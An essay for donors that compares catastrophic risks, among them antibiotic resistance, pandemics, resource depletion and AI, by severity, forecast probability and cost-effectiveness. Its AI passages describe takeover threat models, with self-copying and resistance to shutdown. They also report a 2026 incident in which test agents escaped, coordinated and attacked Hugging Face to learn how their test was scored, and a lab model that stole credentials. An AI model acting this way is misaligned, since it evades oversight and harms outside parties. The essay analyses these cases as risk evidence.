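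Open Philanthropy's *Antibiotic Resistance* (2013) quotes both warnings but is less pessimistic. About three-quarters of the twentieth century's fall in American deaths from infection came before doctors used antibiotics widely, so most of that progress would remain if antibiotics stopped working. Open Philanthropy knew of no systematic estimate of how many people would die.

As a crude estimate, if losing antibiotics reversed that entire decline of 220 deaths per 100,000 people everywhere, about 18 million more people would die each year in a world of eight billion. That would be worse than a COVID-19 pandemic every year, but births, at roughly 130 million a year, would still far outnumber deaths.

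Funders and doctors do not always mean the same thing by "catastrophe". In 2014 Open Philanthropy listed antibiotic resistance among potential global catastrophic risks, whereas its 2026 investigation, published under the organisation's new name, measures the yearly burden of resistance on health. The medical review *Antibiotic Resistance and the Return to a Pre-Antibiotic Era* has "global catastrophe" in its subtitle and supports the phrase with the number of people resistance already kills. Donors who read both literatures need to check which harm the writer is counting.

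### Pandemics

Natural pandemics usually begin when a virus or bacterium passes from an animal to a person. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed about 50 million people by the most common estimate, nearly 3 per cent of the world's population, though published estimates range from 17 million to 100 million. Many victims died of bacterial pneumonia that followed the virus, so antibiotic resistance would make a similar pandemic deadlier. The WHO estimated that COVID-19 led to 14.9 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021, about 0.2 per cent of the world's population.

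These figures complicate the first row of the table. Averaged over the years from 1918 to 2021, the two pandemics killed about 620,000 people a year, fewer than the Lancet figure for antibiotic resistance. Adding the more than 40 million people who have died of AIDS raises the average to about a million, roughly level with antibiotic resistance. In 2021 alone, COVID-19 killed far more people than antibiotic resistance did. A charity that quotes deaths "a year" should say which years it means.

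The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, when nobody understood infection. Kingdoms, universities and trade survived, and the population eventually recovered. This suggests that a natural pandemic could kill a large share of the population but is fairly unlikely to cause extinction. As a disease spreads, survivors often become immune, healthy people keep their distance, and some remote communities may escape it.

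Engineered pandemics could be worse than any in history, because someone could deliberately make a pathogen more dangerous than those found in nature, or a laboratory could release one by accident. The available severity figures come from invented scenarios. In 2018 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran Clade X, an exercise in which current and former American officials responded to an imaginary virus engineered by terrorists. In the scenario, 150 million people had died after 20 months. The organisers chose the number to test how officials would make decisions, and it is neither a forecast nor an upper limit.

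The most extreme pandemic scenarios involve billions of deaths, but it would be much harder for a disease to kill everyone than to kill most people, because it would have to reach islands, ships and people who had isolated themselves. Founders Pledge's guide for donors, *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, discusses both extinction and the collapse of civilisation, and adds that reducing biological risks is especially important for donors who place a high value on the long-term future. Pandemic charities can therefore compete with AI charities on the stricter measures too, although it is harder for them to make the case based on extinction.

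### Resource depletion

The best-known warning about resource depletion is *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues. They wrote it for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and business leaders, and used a computer model to simulate population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources up to 2100.

In the model's standard run, industry grows until it has used up the easily extracted deposits. Each further tonne of metal or fuel then costs more to extract, which leaves less money for farms, factories and hospitals, and both output and population fall during the twenty-first century. Doubling the resources in the model makes growth last longer, until pollution ends it. The runs are meant to illustrate how the system tends to behave, not to predict dates.

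Sinick's 2010 post on SIAI quoted a similar warning from Mikhail Gromov, a leading mathematician. Gromov expected the Earth to run out of basic resources, including water, soil, rare metals and oil, in about 50 years, though possibly 40 or 70. He thought people talked too little about soil exhaustion, and he believed humanity could solve these problems if education prepared enough people in time. Sinick took Gromov more seriously than he took Yudkowsky, but admitted that neither had backed up his claims.

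Many economists think prices stop most shortages from becoming disasters. As copper gets scarce, its price rises, so mining companies open poorer deposits, scrap dealers recycle more, and manufacturers switch to aluminium or glass fibre. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet on this with Paul Ehrlich, a biologist who expected severe shortages. They chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Ehrlich would win if the total price, adjusted for inflation, was higher in 1990. The world's population grew by about 800 million in those ten years, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

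Simon was lucky in the timing of his bet with Ehrlich. Metal prices were high when it began, and economists who later tested other ten-year periods since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. But even a win for Ehrlich in 1990 would have been weak evidence of a coming catastrophe, because industry can cope with more expensive metals.

The argument from prices works less well for soil and water. A farmer who pumps from a shared underground reserve usually pays for the electricity but not for the water, so farmers see no price rise as the level falls. Crops have no substitute for water, and desalination is too expensive for most farms, especially far from the sea. A few centimetres of soil can take centuries to form, but a farmer in debt may need this year's harvest too badly to protect the soil.

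In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon another bet, on 15 trends that included the amount of farm soil per person. Simon refused because he was willing to bet on measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy, but not on physical conditions that might not affect it. His objection was reasonable, since farmers have learned to grow more food per person on less land per person. But higher yields often depend on irrigation, so they do not show that farmers can manage without that water.

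The plausible worst case for resource depletion is a cluster of regional failures. Several major grain-growing areas might run out of groundwater within a few years, exporters might ban sales abroad, and countries that import their food might starve or go to war. Millions of people could die, and far more if states with nuclear weapons fought each other. Extinction is much harder to imagine, because shortages arrive unevenly and a smaller population needs less food and water.

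### AI

In a loss-of-control disaster, an AI system pursues aims that its developers never intended, and people cannot stop it. Developers train these systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so they cannot be sure a system that behaves well in tests will also behave well in new situations.

If such a system could plan far ahead, it would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could not achieve its aims once off. It might copy itself to other computers, earn or steal money, and persuade people to act for it. People could then die because they got in its way, or because it took the land and energy they needed.

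Yudkowsky described a very fast AI catastrophe in *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014). In his story, decades of progress against poverty leave the world richer and apparently better prepared for emergencies. Then one night an AI rapidly improves itself, and by the next day it has turned the Earth into something of very little value. Other people worry more about a slow catastrophe, in which companies and governments hand over one decision after another to AI until they can no longer take them back.

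AI could also cause a disaster while doing exactly what somebody wants. People could use it to build weapons or attack infrastructure. A small group could also use it to seize power and keep that power indefinitely, since machines could replace the soldiers and police who might otherwise refuse orders. Some of these harms overlap with the other risks. If AI helps someone start a pandemic, a fundraiser can count the deaths under either risk, but should not count them under AI and then call pandemics the smaller problem.

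The worst case is extinction, and losing control of AI could cause it in a way that the other risks could not. A hostile AI could adapt to people's defences and, unlike a virus, search for those who had fled to an island.

The worst-case AI scenario assumes a system that can outwit every government and run mines, power stations and factories without human help. Sceptics reply that such a system would depend on human workers for years, which would give people time to notice and resist. A takeover might also leave most people alive if the system had no reason to kill them. Researchers can check their ideas about pandemics against past outbreaks, but they have no past AI takeover to study, so estimates of how bad the worst case would be depend heavily on these assumptions.

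### Disasters that leave survivors

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greatest difference between the first two. Open Philanthropy cites his view that the difference between the last two is very much greater, because the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and survivors could have descendants for much of that time.

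Some SIAI supporters similarly left nuclear war and resource shortages out of the comparison because they thought people would survive them, and they were probably right. In *Nature Food*, Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that famine after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, which would leave over two billion alive. Sinick replied that if a disaster permanently kept humanity from a far better future, most of what people fear losing through extinction would still be lost.

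Sinick used Bostrom's broad definition of existential risk, which Yudkowsky also accepted. They could therefore agree on which outcomes counted and still disagree about how likely survivors were to recover.

Counting only extinction would also be a problem for AI charities, because it would exclude some AI disasters. Nearly everyone might survive if a dictator used AI to hold power for ever, or if an AI ran the world and kept people as dependants. A charity that counts these outcomes must also count other permanent disasters, so it cannot dismiss nuclear war just because some people would survive it.

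Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed recovery from global catastrophes at length in 2014. Karnofsky drew a curve of living standards and human control over the environment, which stayed flat for most of history and rose sharply after the Industrial Revolution. He accepted, for the sake of argument, that a future in which humanity settles space could be worth vastly more than the present. Humanity would reach that future only if the curve kept rising.

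But he said nobody fully understood why growth had taken off. It might have needed a rare combination of cooperation, scientific culture and peaceful negotiation that survivors might not be able to recreate. He concluded that people should fear a collapse in living standards about as much as extinction.

Yudkowsky agreed that a permanent collapse would be an existential catastrophe, but wanted to separate disasters by how likely they were to be permanent. He pointed out that an event with a 90 per cent chance of destroying humanity's future and one with a 1 per cent chance differ by a ratio of 90 to one. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but thought the percentages involved too much guesswork to support such large differences.

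The ratio is very sensitive to the guesses. If the milder disaster is 90 times as likely to happen, the two matter equally. If its chance of being permanent is also 10 per cent instead of 1, it matters ten times as much as the more severe one.

According to Muehlhauser and colleagues, Karnofsky then drew pie charts for bioterrorism and climate change. Each had a large slice for catastrophe and a tiny one for existential risk, and Yudkowsky did not disagree with either. Yudkowsky thought global warming could cause extinction only by starting a war with biological weapons or causing a collapse from which people never recovered. Muehlhauser mentioned research on whether 10,000 survivors could repopulate the Earth. Karnofsky was less concerned about their numbers than about whether their descendants would industrialise again. He thought this fairly likely, but still wanted the list of risks to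 include any disaster that might prevent it.

Resource depletion matters here even if it could never kill everyone by itself. Yudkowsky had heard the argument that survivors could not rebuild an industrial civilisation because people have already extracted the easy oil, and was extremely sceptical of it. Karnofsky did not know about the oil but could imagine many other ways for a recovery to fail. Neither man offered much evidence. Survivors would find less oil near the surface than their ancestors did, but they would also inherit books, tools and cities full of refined metal.

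These differences affected what each man thought worth investigating. Muehlhauser complained that Karnofsky's team was studying catastrophes that "knowably don't matter" if most of the value lies in the far future. But Karnofsky was also considering extreme outcomes. He was interested in geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to limit warming) because it would be most useful if warming turned out much worse than expected.

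Yudkowsky also thought the future was unlikely to follow Karnofsky's curve. He said that people who worried about existential risk expected either ruin or a great future to come from something unlike the present, such as self-improving AI. He thought economic growth might not prepare the world for such a change and might even hasten it. Karnofsky also expected sudden changes, probably including AI as capable as people, but he thought such AI was overwhelmingly likely to be good and that a richer, more peaceful world would handle the dangers better.

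Yudkowsky asked whether their different pictures of AI could explain the whole disagreement, and Karnofsky said it was possible. If so, a fundraiser trying to persuade a donor like Karnofsky should spend less time defining existential risk and more time explaining why advanced AI would be hard to control.

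## Comparing the probabilities

A donor who accepts that AI could do more harm than any rival risk still needs to know how likely that harm is. Fundraisers often answer by listing a percentage for each risk. Some of these figures come from counting past events and others are one person's considered guess, but fundraisers present them as if they were all measured in the same way.

### Counting, projecting and guessing

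The probability of an asteroid impact is the easiest to estimate, because geologists can date craters and astronomers can count the large objects that cross the Earth's orbit. An asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance in any one century is about one in a million.

The record for natural pandemics is patchier. Williams, summarising a 2022 forecasting tournament, reports that participants looked up how often a disease has killed more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years. They mostly settled on 0.3 to 0.35 per cent a year. At 0.3 per cent, the chance of at least one such outbreak in the 78 years to 2100 is 1 − 0.997^78, or about 21 per cent. Most forecasters then lowered their estimates because vaccines and antibiotics have made people safer. But no outbreak has come close to killing everyone, so estimating the chance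 of extinction still requires a guess.

Humanity's age puts a rough limit on the total risk of extinction from natural causes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction were 1 per cent a century, the chance of surviving this long would be 0.99^2,000, or about two in a billion. If the risk were 1 in 10,000 a century, the chance of survival would be 82 per cent. This argument cannot limit the risk from technologies that are a few decades old or not yet built.

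Antibiotic resistance already kills about a million people a year, so the uncertainty is about how many more will die. The Lancet forecast of 33 to 46 million deaths by 2050 extends observed trends. A fundraiser who puts this forecast next to the "1 in 10" figure for AI is comparing a number of deaths with a probability.

There are almost no past cases of engineered pandemics or AI takeovers from which to estimate a probability. Williams notes that most forecasters started from a rate of zero for the use of biological weapons by non-state actors, but from a higher rate for states, because Japan used them against China in the Second World War.

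Some people estimate the risk from AI by breaking it into steps. Hadshar gives the example of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who looked ahead to 2070. He gave a 65 per cent chance that people will be able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically, an 80 per cent chance that there will be strong incentives to use them, a 40 per cent chance that safe versions will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive, and a 65 per cent chance that some of the dangerous ones will seek power and do enormous damage. Multiplying these gives about 14 per cent, and his further steps brought the chance of an existential catastrophe down to 5 per cent. If each of the first four figures were ten points lower, the 14 per cent would fall to about 6. The method lets readers see where they disagree with Carlsmith, but every number is still his judgement.

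### Ord's table

Many appeals take their figures from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics. His total for all risks was 1 in 6.

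*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers are not completely objective and are meant only to show "the right order of magnitude". His estimates for AI and engineered pandemics differ by only a factor of three, so by that standard they hardly separate the two risks.

James Fodor put the risk from AI by 2120 at 0.0005 per cent, or 1 in 200,000, which is 20,000 times lower than Ord's figure. In *Critical Review of The Precipice*, he answers people who say the exact number hardly matters because AI deserves more attention either way. He points out that Ord's main thesis, that humanity is passing through a short period of unusually high risk, depends on the high numbers being roughly right.

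One volunteer raising money for MIRI online used Ord's figures near the top of the appeal. The volunteer wrote that scientists who research existential risks put the chance of AI destroying humanity's long-term potential within 100 years at 1 in 10, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a natural pandemic and 1 in 1,000 for climate change. The figures, the period and the description of the outcome all match Ord's. The volunteer also recommended Ord's book to readers.

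The volunteer attributed the estimates to "scientists", but they come from one philosopher, and the volunteer left out his figure for engineered pandemics. By his estimates, AI is 1,000 times as dangerous as natural pandemics alone, but about three times as dangerous once engineered pandemics are included. A donor choosing between an AI charity and a pandemic charity needs the omitted figure most. The volunteer also said that experts in the field put the risk from AI "a lot higher than 1/10". Some do, but the median answer in the largest survey of them was much lower.

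### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Williams counts 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar swaps the two numbers, but her table includes answers from 88 superforecasters.) Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about near-term political and economic events. The organisers recruited the experts from university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk.

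Participants first made forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters then discussed their answers with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Later the organisers mixed the two groups and encouraged them to persuade each other.

Forecasters cannot be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction, so for questions that reached beyond 2030 the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast. The most accurate guesses scored highest, and the organisers also gave prizes for well-argued explanations. They kept extinction by pathogens out of the discussions, in case participants spread dangerous ideas, and asked about it in separate surveys.

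The table sets the median answers beside Ord's. In the tournament, extinction meant a world population below 5,000.

| Risk | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Experts: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
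| All causes | 17% | 6% | 1% |

AI comes first in every column. Superforecasters thought extinction much less likely than the experts did, but they rated extinction from AI 38 times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens, compared with three times for the experts. A fundraiser could therefore argue that the more sceptical group gives AI the clearer lead.

That argument has two problems. First, specialists in each subject estimated the risk from their own, so the expert column does not show one group's ranking. The AI figure comes from 29 people and the pathogen figures from seven. Second, AI drops to second among superforecasters if the question is about a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They gave nuclear war a 4 per cent chance of doing that by 2100, AI 2.13 per cent, natural pathogens 1 per cent and engineered pathogens 0.8 per cent.

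The organisers also asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000 between the risks. Both groups gave the largest share to AI, even though superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than an AI one.

### Why few people changed their minds

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would together produce estimates everyone could accept, but the two groups ended about as far apart on AI as they had begun.

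Part of the reason may be practical. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the subject in the meantime. Others found written comments a poor way to settle such complicated questions. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters.

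Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when nobody could soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

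The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a 2023 study in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, debating in writing and holding video calls. The worried group's median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

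The two groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming, and both put the chance by 2100 at about 90 per cent. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, which the worried group was more willing to accept.

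The researchers looked for events before 2030 that would narrow the gap between the groups. If the testing organisation METR or a similar group found that AI systems had developed abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown, the gap would close by only about 5 per cent, and this was one of the best events they found. The sceptics said demonstrations of that kind would persuade them more than theory. A fundraiser with a sceptical audience would therefore do better to describe what systems have done in tests than to repeat the theory at greater length.

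### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a larger group several times a year. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes this panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. In May and June 2026 the institute asked them how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median answer of 2 per cent if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10 per cent if progress is so fast that by then AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. With fast progress, the median for a disaster of that size from any cause was 15 per cent.

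To get a single number from these answers, a donor has to decide how likely each pace of progress is. If fast progress had a 25 per cent chance and slow progress 75 per cent, the risk would be 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2, or 4 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's first report on the panel presented such probabilities as the experts' own, but the institute had asked the experts to predict how the panel would later judge the pace of AI. It revised the report after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

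Other recent figures are higher but come from narrower groups. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent loss of control before 2100. That September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that this was his personal view, not the company's. Geoffrey Hinton called 10 per cent "not an unreasonable estimate", but IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

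Recent figures for pandemics are harder to compare. In October 2024, three members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) gave an average estimate of 2.2 per cent for biological weapons, but they were estimating a possible precursor of an existential catastrophe, so the figure is not comparable with Ord's 1 in 30. Subtracting the AI panel's 10 per cent from its 15 does not give a pandemic figure either, because the remainder would include nuclear war and every other cause, and medians cannot simply be subtracted. For extinction, the comparison between AI and pandemics still relies largely on Ord's table and the 2022 tournament.

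### How far to trust the numbers

Experts on a danger usually chose the subject because it worries them. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The February 2026 survey has the same weakness, and a commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* pointed out that AI ethicists were unlikely to attend a "summit on existential security". But selection affects the estimates for other risks too. Williams thinks the tournament's biological experts were probably more worried than most people in their field, because the organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. The bias therefore does more to inflate the experts' figures than to put AI first. The superforecasters, who were not chosen for their worries, also put AI first.

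Surveys that look alike can ask about very different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts saw a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years if safeguards do not improve. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, so a very expensive computer failure that killed nobody would count. That figure can hardly be compared with Ord's 10 per cent. Even within one study, the definition can greatly change the answer. The sceptics who gave 0.12 per cent to an AI catastrophe in 2023 gave 1 per cent to an event, from any cause, that killed more than 60 per cent of people within five years.

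The wording of a question can matter even more. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 per cent. When it asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave different examples, the median was 1 in 15 million. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025) calculates that the change of wording lowered the median by a factor of 750,000. Answers were pulled towards the numbers in view, an effect psychologists call "anchoring". Anchoring may also have affected the tournament's experts, because their background material listed earlier estimates for AI, most of them around 5 per cent.

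An employee of the institute replied that experts already had their own views and that superforecasters were used to thinking in probabilities, so the effect on both groups was probably smaller. That is plausible, but a smaller effect could still be a factor of a thousand. The superforecasters had the same list of estimates and still arrived at less than half a per cent. A donor cannot tell how much of the experts' 3 per cent comes from the format until someone asks experts the question in both forms.

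The tournament offers some evidence about which group to trust, since 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average chance of 9.7 per cent, while experts had given them 24.6 per cent.

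That makes it harder to dismiss the experts on AI just because superforecasters have better records elsewhere. But the experts were less accurate than superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The experts may simply expect all technology to advance quickly. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the most accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than the least accurate.

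Reciprocal scores support lower estimates. The five AI experts who best predicted other people's answers gave AI a 0.24 per cent chance of causing extinction, compared with 3 per cent for AI experts as a whole. But that is only five people, and knowing what others think is different from knowing what will happen. Superforecasters scored better because they predicted one another well, which may only mean that they talk to each other a lot.

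The tournament's forecasts are still useful. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats them as the "gold standard" for biological catastrophes because participants spent dozens of hours on them and had reasons to be careful, though it acknowledges that they may be wrong. The forecasts are rough, but participants argued over them, which makes them better than estimates that nobody has challenged.

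Advocates can make rough figures more misleading by quoting only the high ones. An appeal that mentions Hubinger's 10 per cent but not the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent leaves out the forecasters with the best general record. Including the lower figure need not lose donors, though fundraisers may fear it will. A 0.38 per cent chance of killing eight billion people is an expected toll of about 30 million. An honest appeal might read: "In 2022, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and skilled general forecasters put it at 0.4 per cent."

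### The AI incidents of 2026

Critics also object that these forecasts are speculation. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who previously worked on safety at OpenAI, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they resemble religious arguments. Nobody would survive to confirm a forecast of human extinction, but people can test some of the claims behind it, such as whether AI systems ever escape their developers' control and act against their wishes.

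In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, when a large group of them broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI said it realised only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

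Anthropic has found similar behaviour in controlled experiments. Financial Express describes a model that broke out of a simulated environment, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure to complete its task. Because the environment was simulated, this result alone does not show what would happen outside a laboratory, but the attack on Hugging Face hit a real company.

These events partly answer the charge that AI risk is speculative. Theorists had long predicted that capable systems would pursue a goal in ways their developers had not intended and get round restrictions that stood in the way, and this has now happened. The AI panel's 2026 estimates do not account for the attack, because the survey closed on 10 June.

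The incidents do not show that such systems could kill everyone, which would take physical means as well as stolen passwords. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that building a virus depends on sequence, temperature and order, and that one misplaced part can make the whole thing collapse. A more capable system might overcome such obstacles or trick people into helping, but the July attack is not evidence that it could. Hubinger himself says the risk from today's models is low.

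Estimating the probability of catastrophe from one incident also requires a prior estimate based on all the other evidence. Suppose a sceptic who starts at 0.12 per cent and a worried researcher who starts at 20 per cent agree that an attack like July's is twice as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in one that is not. By Bayes' rule, each should double the odds, which moves the sceptic to 0.24 per cent and the researcher to 33 per cent. Although they agree about the evidence, the gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to 33. To reach 10 per cent, the sceptic would have to think the attack more than 90 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, and nothing METR found supports a ratio that high.

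## Asking where the next dollar does most

A donor who has estimated how likely and how bad each disaster would be still needs to know how much a gift would reduce the risk. Suppose AI is ten times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, but a million dollars removes 1 per cent of the pandemic risk and only 0.05 per cent of the AI risk. The money would then do twice as much good if spent on preventing pandemics.

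Many funders in this field judge where the next dollar would do most by considering a problem's scale, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, explains this approach in detail in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. The nonprofit credits Coefficient Giving with the idea and developed it further with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute.

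### Three ratios

*Scale* is the good done for each per cent of the problem solved. *Tractability*, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the percentage of the problem solved for each per cent by which resources grow. *Neglectedness* is the percentage by which one extra dollar increases those resources. Multiplied together, they give:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

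The percentage of the problem solved cancels because it is on the bottom of the first fraction and the top of the second. The percentage increase in resources cancels in the same way.

Suppose a disease kills a million people a year, the world spends $100 million on it, and a 1 per cent increase in spending prevents 0.1 per cent of those deaths. An extra $1 million is a 1 per cent increase, so it would prevent 1,000 deaths a year. If the world already spent $1 billion on the disease, the same $1 million would be an increase of only 0.1 per cent and would prevent 100 deaths a year.

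80,000 Hours used to score a problem's tractability by general impression. It now asks what share of the problem people would solve by doubling the resources spent on it. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests that a doubling might cut the damage by 10 to 100 per cent where progress is easy, and by 1 per cent where it is slow.

Because problems differ so much, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, on which two extra points mean ten times as much. A problem that receives $10 million a year scores 8 for neglectedness, and one that receives $1 billion scores 4. Users can add the three scores instead of multiplying the factors. A one-point gap between two donors' totals, such as 24 and 25, is easy to overlook, but it means their estimates differ by a factor of about three.

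### Where the formula misleads

The units cancel only if all three figures describe the same problem. Counting deaths from every kind of pandemic, but only the money spent addressing engineered ones, greatly overstates how much good a gift does.

How broadly each problem is defined also affects the comparison. 80,000 Hours points out that "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health", because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. A fundraiser can make a cause look stronger by comparing a narrow problem, such as "extinction from misaligned AI", with a broad one, such as "pandemics", which includes seasonal influenza planning, hospital stockpiles and much else that has little to do with extinction. A fair comparison would be with engineered pandemics that could end civilisation.

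Donors also risk double counting. People ordinarily call a problem tractable if the next million dollars would achieve a lot. That might be partly because few people have spent anything on the problem yet, so a donor who then gives extra credit for neglect has counted the same advantage twice. Defining tractability as how much doubling the resources would achieve avoids this, but few people are used to making that judgement.

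Some of the effort on a problem is also indirect, which makes it hard to count. Few institutes work directly on the causes of ageing, but much ordinary biomedical research helps to explain them. 80,000 Hours counts only the direct effort and then lowers the problem's tractability score, reasoning that other researchers will already have tried many of the promising ideas. Similarly, engineers who only want a reliable AI product may solve some safety problems.

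The formula also allows tractability to be negative. Critics of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI believe it increased AI risk, and if they are right, more grants like it would have done more harm.

Sometimes a funder can skip the three factors. To judge a telescope that would find dangerous asteroids, a funder only needs to know its price, how much risk it would remove and whether somebody else would pay for it, not how much the world spends on asteroids in total. The formula is more useful when funders have no direct estimate of what a project would achieve, as is usual in AI safety, but then they have to guess at least one of the three factors.

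### How Open Philanthropy chose its causes

In 2014 Open Philanthropy, then part of GiveWell, wanted to choose a few catastrophic risks to fund. Berger (2014), in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, compared the candidates on importance, crowdedness and tractability. He thought such risks did well as a group on the first two. Governments and insurers tend to neglect improbable disasters, and many of the people who would benefit from prevention are not yet born, so they cannot vote. Tractability was the weak point, because people get little practice at preventing such rare events and a funder would struggle to tell whether its money was helping.

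Berger then ruled out most of the candidates, for different reasons:

- **Asteroids** were tractable but already had attention. NASA had tracked 93 per cent of the nearby ones large enough to cause a possible global catastrophe.
- **Volcanic eruptions** looked more worrying than asteroids, but nobody could prevent one or predict it well.
- **Nuclear weapons** could do as much harm as anything on the list, but other foundations were already spending tens of millions of dollars a year on them.
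- **Antibiotic resistance** was unlikely to threaten civilisation, because humanity had survived without antibiotics until about 1940. Berger also expected other funders to act as the problem grew.

Where antibiotic resistance ranks depends on how harm is measured. Here the measure was the effect on humanity's long-run course. A funder that instead counted lives lost each year could apply the same three criteria and put antibiotic resistance near the top.

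Of the three remaining risks, Berger would have picked biosecurity first, geoengineering second and AI third. He thought each might have at least a 1 per cent chance of causing extreme harm within 50 to 100 years, and very little private money went to any of them. Biosecurity had the further advantage of covering a present danger, influenza, as well as a speculative future one. The American government also spent billions on it, so a small funder might improve how a much larger budget was used.

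Berger was unsure about AI. Most AI researchers did not seem to fear powerful autonomous systems, and he was inclined to defer to them. But he had seen no rigorous public assessment that supported their lack of concern, and he thought one would be worth funding even if it proved them right. His colleague Karnofsky, using the same criteria and much the same evidence, added a note to the post saying that he rated AI considerably higher, because the stakes could justify the work even if its chance of success was low.

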